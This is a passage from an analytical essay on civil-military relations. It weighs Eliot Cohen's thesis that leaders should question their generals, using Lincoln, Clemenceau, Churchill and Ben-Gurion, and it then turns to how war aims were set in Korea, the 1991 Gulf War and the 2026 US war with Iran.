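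Cohen also saw a problem with McChrystal's successor, General David Petraeus, whose reputation was so high that the White House had "hired someone it can't fire". This shifted the balance towards Petraeus, although Cohen trusted him not to misuse it. Cohen thought dismissing McChrystal had won Obama some credibility with the military, which would help if Obama and Petraeus later disagreed about the war.

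## What Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion did

Three of Cohen's four statesmen ended up seeking a different peace from the one they had first wanted. A case supports the strong claim that questioning changes aims only if the leader came to want something different because of what he learned while arguing with soldiers about their plans. A government may also change its aims because its army loses, an ally objects or the cabinet votes.

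### Lincoln

By the end of January 1862 the main Union army had spent six months near Washington without a major attack. George McClellan commanded it and was also general-in-chief of all the Union armies. On 31 January Lincoln ordered him to seize a point on the railway south-west of Manassas Junction, in Virginia, and to move by 22 February. McClellan asked whether the order was final or he could put his objections in writing, and Lincoln let him do so.

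On 3 February, without waiting for McClellan's objections, Lincoln compared their two plans in *Message to George B. McClellan*. McClellan wanted to take the army by water down Chesapeake Bay and up the Rappahannock River to Urbana, then march to a railway terminus on the York River. Lincoln wanted to march straight to the railway near Manassas. He promised to give up his plan if McClellan could satisfy him on five points, printed in the government's published war records, *Series I Volume V- Serial 5*. Lincoln asked whether McClellan's plan would not take far more time and money, how it made victory more certain, and how it made victory more valuable. He also asked whether victory would not in fact be less valuable, since it would break no great line of the enemy's communications, and whether the army would not find retreat harder if it lost.

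Lincoln asked how two plans compared in cost, chance of success, value and risk, and committed himself to accepting a good answer. He did not ask what peace either plan would bring. Even when he asked about the value of a victory, he judged it by its effect on the enemy's lines of communication.

McClellan replied at length to Edwin Stanton, the secretary of war. He began with his own achievements, recalling that he had found "a mere collection of regiments cowering on the banks of the Potomac". He then argued that the lower Chesapeake offered the shortest land route to Richmond, the Confederate capital, over roads an army could use all year. In March his generals voted eight to four for his plan, and Lincoln gave way. The Confederates then withdrew from Manassas, so McClellan landed further south and advanced up the peninsula between the York and James rivers. Lincoln held back a corps to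 protect Washington. McClellan came within a few miles of Richmond before the Confederates drove him back to the James in early July.

Grimsley (2024), reviewing George Rable's book *Conflict of Command*, objects that Lincoln had no confidence in this operation and undermined it several times, and that a great war president who felt that way should have forbidden it. This criticism of Lincoln is fair, and it is awkward for Cohen. Lincoln's questions exposed a disagreement, but he neither fully accepted McClellan's case nor overruled him.

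Historians also disagree about Lincoln's wider record. T. Harry Williams, whose *Lincoln and His Generals* (1952) shaped the usual view, thought Lincoln a better natural strategist than any of his generals. *The Grand Design*, the Civil War Monitor's review of a book by Donald Stoker, reports his opposite finding that Lincoln's constant interference did not help the war effort. Stoker complains that Lincoln offered suggestions when he should have given orders. He also blames Lincoln for removing McClellan as general-in-chief just as several Union armies were starting to advance, which left nobody to coordinate them.

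Lincoln seems to have taken a different approach with Ulysses Grant, who became general-in-chief in March 1864. On 30 April he wrote to Grant, "The particulars of your plans I neither know nor seek to know" (*The Papers And Writings Of Abraham Lincoln, Volume Seven*, 2009). Many readers take this as proof that Lincoln left the war to the soldiers once he had found a good general.

Lincoln could leave the "particulars" to Grant because they agreed on the outline. Grant meant to attack on several fronts at once, which Lincoln had been asking for since before he questioned McClellan. House Divided, a Dickinson College archive, reproduces Lincoln's "general idea of this war" from 13 January 1862, which was to threaten the Confederates with superior forces at different points at the same time.

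Lincoln also kept asking Grant questions. When Grant wrote in July 1864 that he would make a "desperate effort" to gain a position, Lincoln replied that he hoped it would not be desperate in the sense of great loss of life. On 25 February 1865, he asked whether Grant had considered that a planned cavalry move might leave the Shenandoah Valley open as a route into Maryland and Pennsylvania. Two days later, after hearing from Grant and others, Lincoln told Grant he was no longer anxious. He had probed the plan, in Cohen's sense, and left it unchanged.

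Lincoln sent Grant a better-known telegram on 3 August 1864. Grant wanted General Philip Sheridan to pursue the Confederates threatening Washington "to the death". Lincoln agreed, but warned him that nobody in Washington intended to carry out the orders he had already given, and that it would not happen "unless you watch it every day and hour, and force it". A critical review of Cohen's book in the Claremont Review of Books misreads the telegram as an order to keep destroying Confederate armies.

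Meanwhile the war aim had changed. Lincoln began the war to restore the Union, and he stopped two generals, John Frémont and David Hunter, when they tried to free slaves in their commands. In an April 1864 letter to A. G. Hodges, a Kentucky editor, Lincoln wrote that he had appealed three times to the loyal slave states in the spring and summer of 1862 to accept compensated emancipation. After they refused, he believed he had to choose between surrendering the Union and turning to the black population for help. By the time he wrote to Hodges, he counted a gain of about 130,000 soldiers, seamen and labourers.

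McClellan had argued for the original aim shortly before Lincoln abandoned it. In *General George B. McClellan to President Abraham Lincoln*, written from his camp on the James on 7 July 1862, he advised against confiscating property and against abolishing slavery by force, while admitting that his views did not strictly belong to his duties. Lincoln read the letter in camp the next day, and two weeks later he presented a draft emancipation proclamation to his cabinet. According to Grimsley, Rable finds that the two men broke over this disagreement more than over strategy. Ethan Rafuse argues that McClellan's real offence was loyalty to the administration's original policy.

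By the summer of 1864, emancipation was one of Lincoln's terms for peace as well as a means of restoring the Union. On 18 July he announced that he would consider any proposal that included peace, the whole Union and "the abandonment of slavery", which meant that he would no longer accept a restored Union that kept slavery. In an interview that a visitor recorded in August, he still described emancipation as a means, saying that he was fighting "for the sole purpose of restoring the Union" and could not do so without it.

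This partly supports Cohen's strong claim, since military need did reshape the aim. But Lincoln learned of that need from the failure of a campaign, the shortage of men and the refusal of the loyal slave states, and he would have learned of it even if he had never sent McClellan the five questions. Moltke's doctrine also allowed military need to change the aim.

Lincoln kept the decision about peace terms to himself until the end of the war. On 3 March 1865, after the Confederate commander Robert E. Lee proposed a meeting, Stanton sent Grant the president's instructions. Grant could discuss the surrender of Lee's army or minor military matters, but he was not to "decide, discuss, or confer upon any political question", and he was to keep pressing his military advantage. Huntington could have approved of this limit as readily as Cohen could, and Bismarck wanted much the same limit on Moltke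 five years later.

### Clemenceau

Georges Clemenceau became prime minister of France in November 1917. France had been fighting for more than three years, and many of its soldiers had mutinied that spring. When deputies asked him for his war aims, he replied that his aim was to win. He wanted Alsace and Lorraine back from Germany, but he said little about what else France should demand if it won.

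Clemenceau spent about one day a week at the front, talking to soldiers in the trenches as well as generals in their headquarters. According to Parker, Cohen thought these visits were perhaps Clemenceau's most powerful way of gathering information and influencing events. Clemenceau had been a doctor and a journalist, and he trusted what he could see for himself.

The most important tactical dispute that winter was over how to meet the German offensive expected in the spring. In December 1917 Philippe Pétain, who commanded the French armies, directed his generals to defend in depth. They were to hold the forward trenches thinly and fight the main battle on a second position further back, so that the opening German bombardment would fall on few men. Several generals disliked giving up French soil that their men had died to hold. Ferdinand Foch, the chief of the general staff in Paris, also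 wanted a more aggressive strategy than Pétain did. Clemenceau had to work with both men, and according to the Claremont Review of Books, Cohen admires how he balanced them.

Clemenceau was better at balancing his generals than at making sure they adopted defence in depth. On the Chemin des Dames, a ridge north-east of Paris, General Denis Duchêne kept most of his infantry well forward, and Pétain allowed it. On 27 May 1918 German guns destroyed much of that force within hours. The Germans advanced about twelve miles that day and reached the river Marne by the end of the month. On 15 July Henri Gouraud's army in Champagne left its front trenches nearly empty and stopped the Germans at the second position.

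Clemenceau had been visiting the front for six months when Duchêne's line broke. A visitor can learn a good deal about morale in a day without learning that a general is ignoring his instructions, particularly if the general's superior tolerates it. Clemenceau was more useful after the defeat, when he defended Foch and Pétain in parliament that June against angry deputies who wanted somebody to blame, although Duchêne lost his command.

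Foch was by then the Allied commander-in-chief, and he and Clemenceau quarrelled that autumn over the Americans. General John Pershing insisted on keeping most of his troops together as an American army. It had been attacking between the Argonne forest and the river Meuse since 26 September, with heavy losses and little progress. Parker says Clemenceau tolerated the American commanders' inexperience and arrogance, and quotes him as saying that if they would not let the French teach them, the Germans would. By 21 October 1918 Clemenceau had lost patience, and that day he wrote Foch a long letter that both men later printed in their memoirs.

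Clemenceau complained to Foch that good American troops were going to waste and that Pershing's obstinacy had defeated Foch. He said that as head of the government he could not let the French army wear itself out without doing everything possible to make an ally's army effective. He added that if Pershing would not obey, it was time to tell President Wilson the truth. Foch replied two days later that of thirty American divisions fit for battle, ten were serving with French or British armies and twenty with Pershing, and he proposed to change that proportion whenever he could. He thought he would get more from Pershing by managing him than by going over his head.

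Foch did not change course. The Americans broke through on 1 November, and Germany signed an armistice on the 11th. Clemenceau had asked a reasonable question about an attack that was causing heavy casualties, but his proposed remedy could have caused a crisis with his most important ally, and he was probably lucky that Foch resisted. Foch also believed that an Allied commander was not the French prime minister's subordinate. Clemenceau gave him friendly advice not to try acting on this belief.

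In this case, the soldier raised the question of war aims. In mid-October 1918, while considering armistice terms, Foch asked Clemenceau whether France intended to annex the German lands west of the Rhine or set up a separate state there. He had good reason to ask, because an armistice would decide which territory the Allied armies held when peace talks began. Clemenceau reminded him that governments decided such questions. Foch then obtained an armistice that put Allied troops on the Rhine.

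Foch wanted to keep Allied troops on the Rhine, and argued that the river should be Germany's western frontier. Clemenceau's government at first asked the peace conference for something close to this, an independent Rhineland under Allied occupation. Wilson and the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, refused. In March 1919 they offered instead to promise that their countries would aid France if Germany attacked. Clemenceau accepted on the condition that German troops stay out of the Rhineland and that the Allies occupy it for up to fifteen years.

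Foch campaigned against the settlement. Parker describes how Foch appealed to Raymond Poincaré, the president of the Republic, encouraged French and British journalists to attack his own government's policy, and threatened to resign. Clemenceau made clear he would accept the resignation, and Foch backed down.

Clemenceau changed his aim after the fighting, under pressure from his allies and against the advice of Foch, his best-known general. He could learn that Wilson and Lloyd George would not support Foch's plan without questioning the plan itself. The critic in the Claremont Review of Books thinks Foch was right and quotes his verdict on the treaty: "This is not peace. It is an armistice for twenty years." The critic asks why Cohen praises the procedure when it led to such a bad peace.

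Later events gave Foch's side a good deal of support, because the US Senate never approved the American guarantee and the British one lapsed with it. But Clemenceau had to choose between a long occupation that his allies opposed and a shorter one with their promise of help, and he could not have known in March that the promise would fail. Nor can anyone show that Germany would have accepted the permanent loss of the Rhineland for longer than it accepted the actual treaty.

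### Churchill

In late January 1941, the British army at home held an invasion exercise code-named VICTOR. Churchill questioned the exercise in a minute to his chiefs of staff dated 30 March, which he later printed in his war memoirs.

Churchill first questioned the exercise's assumption that the Germans had landed five divisions, two of them armoured, on the Norfolk coast against heavy opposition and had them all in action within 48 hours. He presumed the staff had worked out the details of "this remarkable feat" and asked to see them. He wanted to know about the ships, aircraft and losses, and how many tanks, lorries and guns and how much ammunition the Germans had brought. He also asked how many men had landed in the first twelve hours, and what had happened to the transports off the open beach during the two days of fighting.

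He then asked the same officers to plan a British landing of the same size on the French coast, assuming that the Germans controlled the Channel. Any officer writing this plan would soon have to explain why the landing was impossible, and then why the Germans could carry out theirs.

General Sir Alan Brooke, later Lord Alanbrooke, commanded the forces at home and defended the exercise. He and Churchill were still arguing about it in May. Brooke had a reasonable case, because soldiers who need to practise driving an enemy back from the coast must start by supposing that he has reached it. An exercise can therefore make assumptions that favour the enemy without predicting that they will come true. Churchill worried that people would forget this, and that commanders who had seen five German divisions land in an exercise would be reluctant to give up tanks.

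Churchill's generals were reluctant to send more forces abroad. In April 1941 he persuaded his defence committee to send a convoy of tanks to Egypt through the Mediterranean, the quick and dangerous route. In early May Sir John Dill, the head of the army, wrote a paper warning against weakening Britain's defences any further. About 240 tanks arrived on 12 May. Six weeks later Hitler invaded the Soviet Union, an attack his army had been preparing since the winter. Churchill had judged the danger to Britain better than his generals, although the offensive he had sent the tanks for soon failed.

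Brooke became head of the army in December 1941 and spent the rest of the war resisting Churchill. Cohen and Plimpton both draw on his diary. On 29 November 1943, during the Tehran conference, Brooke wrote that he felt more like entering a lunatic asylum than continuing in his job, and asked why politicians imagined they were experts at work they knew nothing about. Plimpton points out that Cohen quoted this entry at a conference in 1993 but left it out of the book. In the entry for 10 September 1944, which Cohen does include, Brooke complained that Churchill had only half the picture in his mind, and wrote, "Never have I admired and despised a man simultaneously to the same extent."

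These entries show how hard unequal dialogue was on Brooke. He often wrote them late at night after long meetings, so they are poor evidence of whether he or Churchill was right. Churchill had appointed him knowing that he would argue, and General Hastings Ismay, Churchill's link with the chiefs of staff, thought Churchill preferred people who stood up to him. Parker cites Ismay's claim that Churchill never overruled his military advisers "on a purely military question". This claim fits awkwardly with Cohen's argument, since Cohen denies that one can mark off purely military questions. Plimpton's examples are more useful. Churchill gave up an attack on northern Norway he had wanted, and accepted General Eisenhower's view that capturing Berlin would waste resources. His chiefs disagreed with him so strongly about strategy against Japan that they all nearly resigned.

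Churchill came closest to questioning soldiers about the aim itself in May 1940. France was collapsing, and Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wanted to find out what peace terms Britain might get through Italy. On 26 May Churchill asked the chiefs of staff whether Britain could hope to fight on alone if France made peace. They replied the next day that Germany had most of the advantages, but that Britain could hold out if its air force, factories and public morale survived. The cabinet decided not to seek terms. If the chiefs had said that Britain could not last three months, Halifax would have had a far stronger case. Military advice can therefore affect an aim, though in this instance it helped Churchill keep the one he already had.

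Churchill and President Roosevelt fixed the final aim in January 1943 at Casablanca, where their chiefs of staff spent about ten days arguing over whether to invade Sicily, how to bomb Germany and how to defeat the U-boats. On 20 January Churchill telegraphed the war cabinet asking its view on demanding "unconditional surrender" from Germany and Japan. He suggested leaving Italy out, to encourage the Italians to break away. The cabinet replied that Italy should be included. On 24 January Roosevelt announced to reporters that the demand applied to all three countries. Churchill told the House of Commons in 1949 that he had first heard the phrase at that press conference, but had to correct himself after checking the records.

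The two leaders questioned their commanders about landing craft every week, but they settled the war's most important political condition without asking the assembled chiefs to study how it might affect German resistance or how much longer it might make the war. Critics have argued ever since that the demand prolonged the fighting by leaving Hitler's German opponents with nothing to offer their generals. Its defenders reply that it reassured the Soviet Union and prevented Germans from claiming, as they had after 1918, that their army had never lost.

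The critic in the Claremont Review of Books admires Churchill's judgment of what victory should mean, but observes that Britain was too weak to achieve that victory and that Churchill could not persuade Roosevelt to share his view. Accounts that concentrate on Churchill and his generals need this correction, because by 1943 he was the junior partner in the alliance and could not change that by questioning them.

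### Ben-Gurion

In December 1946, David Ben-Gurion took charge of defence for the Jewish Agency, which represented the Jews of British-ruled Palestine. He had led a political movement for years but knew little about the Haganah, the Agency's underground militia. From late March 1947, he cleared his calendar for several weeks to learn about it, a period his colleagues called his "seminar". He read files, questioned commanders and filled notebooks with their answers.

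Ben-Gurion asked how many rifles and how much ammunition the Haganah had, how many of its men had trained in anything larger than a platoon, and what its officers and the veterans of the British army thought of each other. He found roughly ten thousand rifles and no tanks or artillery. More importantly, he found that most commanders were preparing for attacks by local Arab bands like those they had fought in the 1930s, while he expected the British to leave and the armies of the neighbouring Arab states to invade.

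Ben-Gurion's seminar is probably the best example of questioning in Cohen's book. He identified the belief behind everyone's planning, decided it was wrong, and began buying heavy weapons abroad and pressing the Haganah to organise itself as an army. This change started earlier than it would have without the seminar, but it was far from complete when five Arab states invaded on 15 May 1948. The Claremont Review of Books describes how he forced his commanders to make the change during operations.

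The seminar gave Ben-Gurion better means to pursue an aim he already had, a Jewish state in Palestine, but he left the size of that state open. The United Nations had voted in November 1947 to divide the country between a Jewish and an Arab state, and the Jewish leadership had accepted the plan. On 12 May 1948, two days before declaring independence, the provisional leadership called in Yigael Yadin, the Haganah's chief of operations, and Israel Galili, who had headed its national command. Yadin put the chances of surviving an invasion at about even. The leaders decided to go ahead anyway, and voted by a majority of one to leave the new state's borders out of the declaration. Ben-Gurion had argued that if they won more land in the war, they should be free to keep it.

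The declaration therefore fits neither the normal theory nor the strong form of Cohen's. The leaders heard the military estimate before they committed, but it did not change their main aim. They chose to wait and see what the army could take before deciding on territory.

Ben-Gurion's authority over that army came into doubt in early July. During a truce he tried to appoint veterans of the British army to important commands, passing over men from the Palmach, the Haganah's strike force. Yadin and several senior colleagues resigned. A committee of five ministers held hearings, where the officers also complained about the attack on Latrun, which blocked the road to Jerusalem. Ben-Gurion had insisted on attacking immediately in late May, although Yadin protested that the brigade was not ready. The attack failed with heavy losses.

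The committee proposed to limit Ben-Gurion's control of the army, and he replied that he would resign. With the truce due to end on 9 July, the ministers dropped the proposal, and he gave up some of the appointments in return. Yigal Allon, the Palmach's commander, led the next big operation on the central front.

For about a week in July 1948 both the generals and the ministers questioned Ben-Gurion's final authority, which is settled in Cohen's model. He kept it because they thought they could not fight without him. Many Palmach officers belonged to Mapam, a left-wing rival of his party. Ben-Gurion said he wanted to end this kind of partisan influence, which Huntington would have called subjective control, and have an army that answered only to the state. His opponents suspected that he wanted to take over that control himself and have an army that answered to him.

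On 26 September Ben-Gurion narrowly lost a cabinet vote on the aim of the war. After Arab forces overran an Israeli post near Latrun, he had proposed an offensive to retake it and push well beyond it into the hill country now called the West Bank, most of which the Transjordanian army held. Jewish extremists had murdered Folke Bernadotte, the United Nations mediator, in Jerusalem nine days earlier, and several ministers feared how other governments would react to a new attack. Ben-Gurion later called the decision a cause for weeping for generations. In October the army attacked the Egyptians in the south instead.

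The critic in the Claremont Review of Books reports that Cohen praises Ben-Gurion for giving up East Jerusalem and the Old City in deference to the United Nations and possible Western allies. Cohen thinks Ben-Gurion stopped just before further success would have turned into failure. In September 1948 Ben-Gurion wanted to go on and his cabinet stopped him, so the praise does not fit that decision. It better fits March 1949, when Allon urged him to take the West Bank as far as the river Jordan and he refused. Some historians doubt that he had wanted the September offensive as much as he later claimed, since he did not bring it back to the cabinet when the army was stronger.

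The reviewer regards the decision to stop as a mistake that led to later wars, and thinks neither Ben-Gurion nor his successors worked out how fighting could produce the peace they wanted. If so, Ben-Gurion questioned his officers about details as small as rifles without examining his own government's strategy in the same way. The reviewer assumes, however, that Israel could have held the West Bank in 1949 and coped with the consequences, which Ben-Gurion had reason to doubt. Israel would have had to govern several hundred thousand more Arabs, and it would have risked a clash with Britain, which had a defence treaty with Transjordan.

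Ben-Gurion's territorial aims grew when the army won and shrank when ministers or foreign governments objected. The seminar influenced those aims indirectly, by helping him build an army that could beat five states. That army gave him choices that a militia would not have.

| Leader | Questioning | What became of the war aim | Effect of the questioning | A different reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
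| Lincoln | Five questions to McClellan on two rival plans, February 1862; continued queries to Grant, 1864–65 | Restoring the Union became restoring it without slavery | Tested the means. Military failure, the need for men and the loyal slave states' refusal changed the aim | The Civil War Monitor reports Stoker's view that Lincoln's interference did not help; Grimsley faults him for allowing a plan he distrusted |
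| Clemenceau | Weekly visits to the front, 1917–18; letter to Foch on American troops, October 1918 | A separate Rhineland became a temporary occupation with Allied guarantees | Little clear effect on the means and none on the aim, which changed under Allied pressure | The Claremont Review of Books critic thinks Foch was right about the Rhineland |
| Churchill | Minute on the assumptions of exercise VICTOR, March 1941 | Victory became unconditional surrender, agreed with Roosevelt | Challenged the case for keeping tanks at home. Military advice in 1940 had supported the existing aim | Brooke thought Churchill saw only half the picture; critics of the surrender demand say it prolonged the war |
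| Ben-Gurion | "Seminar" on the Haganah, spring 1947 | A Jewish state remained the aim; its intended territory grew and then stopped growing | Changed the means a great deal. Battles, the cabinet and foreign pressure decided the territory | The Claremont Review of Books critic thinks it was a mistake to give up East Jerusalem |

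## Whether aims can be settled before the plans are known

Lincoln, Clemenceau and Ben-Gurion all revised their aims after their wars had begun. A supporter of the normal theory can accept this and still call it bad practice. Cohen replies that a government often cannot know what it wants before its staff starts planning. This is the first point on which the two models disagree. Huntington himself is closer to Cohen here than his followers are, because in his account an officer tells ministers which of three policies their forces could carry out.

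### The case for settling the aim first

A staff that has to choose between a night landing and a blockade needs to know whether the government wants its island back quickly, cheaply or undamaged. If nobody tells them, the staff will use their own standard, probably one they know how to meet. General Philip Breedlove, a former NATO supreme commander in Europe, saw something like this in the American war with Iran that began in February 2026. Two months into the war, on the Council on Foreign Relations panel *Military Analysis of the War With Iran*, he said that a government that cannot define its objective will probably pick the wrong tools. The United States had started with the tools it used best, then described its success by how well they were working. The campaign looked much worse when judged by whether Iran had stopped killing its own people or whether its nuclear material had moved.

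Ben Hodges, a former commander of the US Army in Europe, told the panel that stating the objective was the civilian leadership's most important task, because the choice of forces and the budget depend on it. He thought the United States had failed at this in all its recent wars except the 1991 war against Iraq. Officers often make this complaint, and they will probably keep making it if General Dempsey is right that officials almost never start with a well-defined objective.

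A government with a fixed aim also knows when to stop. Without one, ministers may demand more if they are winning, or keep fighting a losing war until they gain something they think justifies the deaths.

### The case for waiting until the plans are known

The opposing argument is that nobody can choose sensibly between aims without knowing how likely each is to succeed and what losses it would involve, and only a plan can provide those estimates. Suppose the government that lost the island values recovering all of it at 100, and a demilitarised island under shared administration at 60. Its staff gives the landing a 50 percent chance of recovering the whole island, with losses in lives and money that ministers would put at 30 on the same scale. A blockade has a 90 percent chance of producing the shared island, with losses of 10. Multiplying each value by its probability and subtracting the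 losses gives 20 for the landing and 44 for the blockade, so the government should fight for the shared island even though it would prefer the whole one.

If the staff then finds a better beach and the landing's chance of success rises to 90 percent, the whole island scores 60 and becomes the better aim, even though the ministers' preferences have not changed.

A believer in the normal theory has a good answer, which is that the values of 100 and 60 did not come from any plan. A government could work out in advance what each outcome is worth to it, give its staff those values, and let the aim follow. This preserves much of the case for deciding early. But cabinets rarely have such a scale, and ministers may find out how many deaths they would accept for an island only when somebody gives them a casualty figure. It is hard to say whether they then discover a preference they already had or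 form a new one.

The staff's estimates may also be wrong, and then the government learns the real figures by fighting. The political scientist Dan Reiter examined this in *How Wars End* (2009), beginning with a theory that treats war as a kind of bargaining. In this theory, each side has reasons to exaggerate its strength, so neither believes the other's claims until they have fought. Battles then bring their estimates closer together, and the side that is doing well should raise its terms while the other lowers them.

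Reiter compared this theory with what leaders decided in wars from the American Civil War to Korea, and it often failed to match their decisions. Governments that did not trust the enemy to keep a bargain held on to their demands through serious defeats, as Britain did in 1940. Even a settlement that requires few concessions is worth little if the enemy can attack again in five years. Reiter's work gives only partial support to the view that leaders learn their aims by fighting, because their existing fear that the enemy will break a bargain can outweigh news from the front. It gives less support to Cohen's strong claim, since a cabinet can learn from a lost battle without questioning a general about his plans.

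### Korea, 1950–51

When North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950, the American aim was to restore the border. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, said four days later that the United States was acting solely to return South Korea to its position before the invasion. By the middle of July, with American troops still retreating, State Department officials were already arguing about whether to unite the country. Those in favour said that a restored border would leave the North free to attack again, the fear that Reiter emphasises. Others thought it too dangerous to send an army towards the Soviet and Chinese frontiers.

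On 11 September, four days before General MacArthur landed at Inchon, far behind the North Korean front, President Truman approved a compromise policy paper, NSC 81/1. It let MacArthur prepare to cross the 38th parallel, the old border, and destroy the North's army. He could cross only if neither the Soviet Union nor China had sent in major forces or announced that it would. This was a sensible way to hold a larger aim, because the paper stated in advance what would rule it out.

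The landing succeeded and the North Korean army collapsed. On 3 October the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, told the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if American troops crossed the parallel, but officials in Washington thought he was bluffing. On 7 October the United Nations General Assembly voted for steps towards a unified Korea. Chinese troops attacked in late October and then withdrew, and the government still let MacArthur continue. He launched an offensive towards the Chinese border on 24 November. The next day a large Chinese army struck his divided forces, which had lost Seoul by early January.

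Cohen's followers have a strong case here. Unification had become the aim because it looked easy, and it looked easy only if China stayed out. The Joint Chiefs of Staff worried about the gap between MacArthur's two main forces but did not order him to close it. General Matthew Ridgway later recalled that when he asked in December why they did not simply tell MacArthur what to do, the head of the air force replied that MacArthur would not obey. Truman, however, had asked the right question himself when he met MacArthur on Wake Island on 15 October. He asked how likely Chinese or Soviet intervention was, and MacArthur said there was very little chance of it.

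After the defeat, Truman's government returned to roughly its first aim. In April 1951 Truman dismissed MacArthur, who had publicly opposed a limited war. A policy paper the next month called for an armistice near the parallel and kept a united Korea as an aim to pursue by political means. Talks began in July, and the two sides signed an armistice two years later.

### The Gulf War, 1991

President George H. W. Bush stated his aims within a week of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990. He wanted Iraq to leave unconditionally, the Kuwaiti government restored, the Gulf secure and American citizens safe. He still had these aims when the bombing started in January 1991, although the plan had changed a good deal, and for the better, after the White House questioned it. In October General Norman Schwarzkopf's staff showed the White House a ground attack straight into the Iraqi defences, and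 warned that they lacked the troops for anything better. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, disliked it. Bush then roughly doubled the force, which let Schwarzkopf go round the Iraqi flank.

This aim was easy to fix early because anyone could see whether Iraqi troops were still in Kuwait. It gave less guidance on what to do about Iraq. General Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had named the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite troops, as the enemy's centre of gravity (AlterNet, *Military experts fear top general is ceding key strategy to Trump*, 2026). This is Clausewitz's term for the main source of an enemy's strength. Bush's directive for the war included destroying the Guard as a fighting force, but on 27 February, after four days of ground fighting, Powell advised stopping and Bush agreed. A large part of the Guard escaped.

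On 3 March Schwarzkopf met Iraqi generals in a tent at Safwan, just inside Iraq. He had received little guidance, so he had drafted his own terms, which Washington approved with few changes. The terms covered prisoners, minefields and keeping the armies apart. The Iraqi delegation asked to fly helicopters because the bombing had destroyed so many bridges, and Schwarzkopf agreed, even to armed ones. Saddam Hussein's forces used them that month against the Shia and Kurdish uprisings, and Schwarzkopf soon said that the Iraqis had suckered him. Bush had encouraged the uprisings in February by urging Iraqis to remove Saddam themselves.

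Lincoln had forbidden Grant to discuss political questions with Lee, but an order like that would not have helped at Safwan, because permission to fly helicopters looked like a military detail. Only someone who knew what the government wanted for Iraq could have seen that it was political. The Security Council set the political terms of the ceasefire in April, when Iraqi forces had largely crushed the uprisings. Bush did not want to occupy Iraq and feared that it might break up. A longer discussion could therefore well have ended with the same aim, though it might still have kept the helicopters on the ground.

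### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *Tactical Success, Strategic Failure?* (Evans, 2026) lists the aims that American officials gave over the first six weeks, starting with three from President Trump on the first day. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, shortened the list at a briefing (Government Executive, *Hegseth leaves Iran war's timeline in Trump's hands*, 2026), and a White House official lengthened it again when speaking to Axios (*Trump's blurry vision of victory in Iran*). JNS's *Trump wants 'real deal' with Tehran that is 'acceptable to me'* (2026) and Reuters' *Trump says US is not looking for an agreement with Iran* (2026) report Trump's positions in the autumn.

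| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Stated aim | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Trump | Remove imminent threats; "freedom for the people"; in effect, a new regime | Evans |
| 2 March | Hegseth | Destroy Iran's missiles, missile production and navy, and prevent it from ever having nuclear weapons | Evans |
| 2 March, hours later | Trump | A similar list, with Iran's allied militias added | Evans |
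| 6 March | Trump | "Unconditional surrender" | Evans |
| 10 March | Hegseth | Missiles, navy and nuclear weapons only, with the end state left to Trump | Government Executive |
| 1 April | White House official | Missiles, navy, militias and nuclear weapons | Axios |
| 8 April | White House | Missiles and drones, the navy and the arms industry | Evans |
| 20 November | Trump | A "real deal"; no Iranian nuclear weapon | JNS |
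| 1 December | Trump | A long-term end to the war, without an agreement | Reuters |

Evans objects that most of these are military objectives, and that the administration never said how they were supposed to bring lasting change in Iran's relations with its neighbours and the United States. A country can lose its navy and remain just as hostile. Kelly Grieco, an analyst at the Stimson Center, disagreed on the Council on Foreign Relations panel. She thought the early targets made it perfectly clear that the initial aim was regime change. The strikes killed the leaders but did not cause defections or a popular uprising. Within about 72 hours, she said, the administration seemed to realise this and fell back on destroying missiles and ships. Her account explains the start of the war better than Evans's does, since killing the supreme leader makes little sense as a first step if the aim was to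 destroy missile factories.

The administration's best defence is that it had one political aim throughout, to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, and that the other aims it listed were ways of reaching it. Trump and Vice-President JD Vance both argued this on 20 November. Most of the lists include that aim, though not the 8 April one. But the aim includes no date or condition for ending the war, and Iran insists on keeping its enriched uranium.

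Iran gave the United States another war aim by closing the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil. Hodges said in April that reopening it had become the main effort. Ships had been free to use the strait before the war, so the United States was now fighting partly to regain access it had in February.

A ceasefire began on 8 April. In June the two governments signed an agreement meant to make it last, but they were exchanging fire again within about three weeks, according to AFP's *Trumps says agreed to more Iran talks but insists truce over* (2026). American strikes resumed in July, and Trump reinstated a blockade of Iran. On 3 November his party lost both houses of Congress. Pakistan Times' *Trump says Iran wants to end war* reports that he then called off Vance's private contacts with hardliners in Tehran.

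By 4 December, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*, the blockade had turned back 163 vessels and Iran was refusing to reopen the strait until the United States met seven conditions. Oil cost over 30 percent more than before the war. The White House said the shipping lanes were safe, while the shipping analysts Kpler had counted at least 19 attacks on vessels between 1 and 27 November. Trump said he needed neither more strikes nor a deal, but also that it would "make sense" for Israel to start bombing again.

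### What General Caine advised

*A rift at the top?* (Nirman, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, privately warned before the war of significant American casualties and weapons shortages. Trump was telling the public that Caine thought the war would be "easily won". *Balancing act*, by Bertrand, Cohen and Britzky for CNN, reports that while Caine drafted options for a possible strike, he called top army, navy and air force officials to his own office because he worried that gathering them at short notice in the Pentagon's secure conference room would draw suspicion.

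In public, Caine kept to military tasks. Greg Jaffe of the *New York Times* described Caine's nearly 14 hours of testimony to Congress that spring. AlterNet summarises Jaffe's report, and Rambler's *Молчание американского генерала оставило вопросы по поводу иранской войны* retells it more fully in Russian. When Senator Gary Peters asked Caine to name Iran's centre of gravity, as Powell had named Iraq's, he said that this was for political leaders to decide. On 12 May another senator asked whether the situation in the strait looked like victory. Caine answered that "only political leaders decide victory or defeat", according to The New Republic's *Top U.S. Military Officer Shatters Trump's Biggest Claims on Iran War*.

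Stephen Biddle, a scholar who has long advised the Pentagon, told Jaffe that finding the centre of gravity is normally a military judgment and not the president's prerogative. Heidi Urben, whose survey of army officers Brooks uses, thought that leaders who discuss only tactics encourage other officers to believe that strategy is somebody else's job. Eliot Cohen approved of Caine's restraint because he thought Caine's political superiors should decide how to talk about the war. This is consistent with Cohen's view that generals should argue in private, so he would judge Caine by what Caine told Trump.

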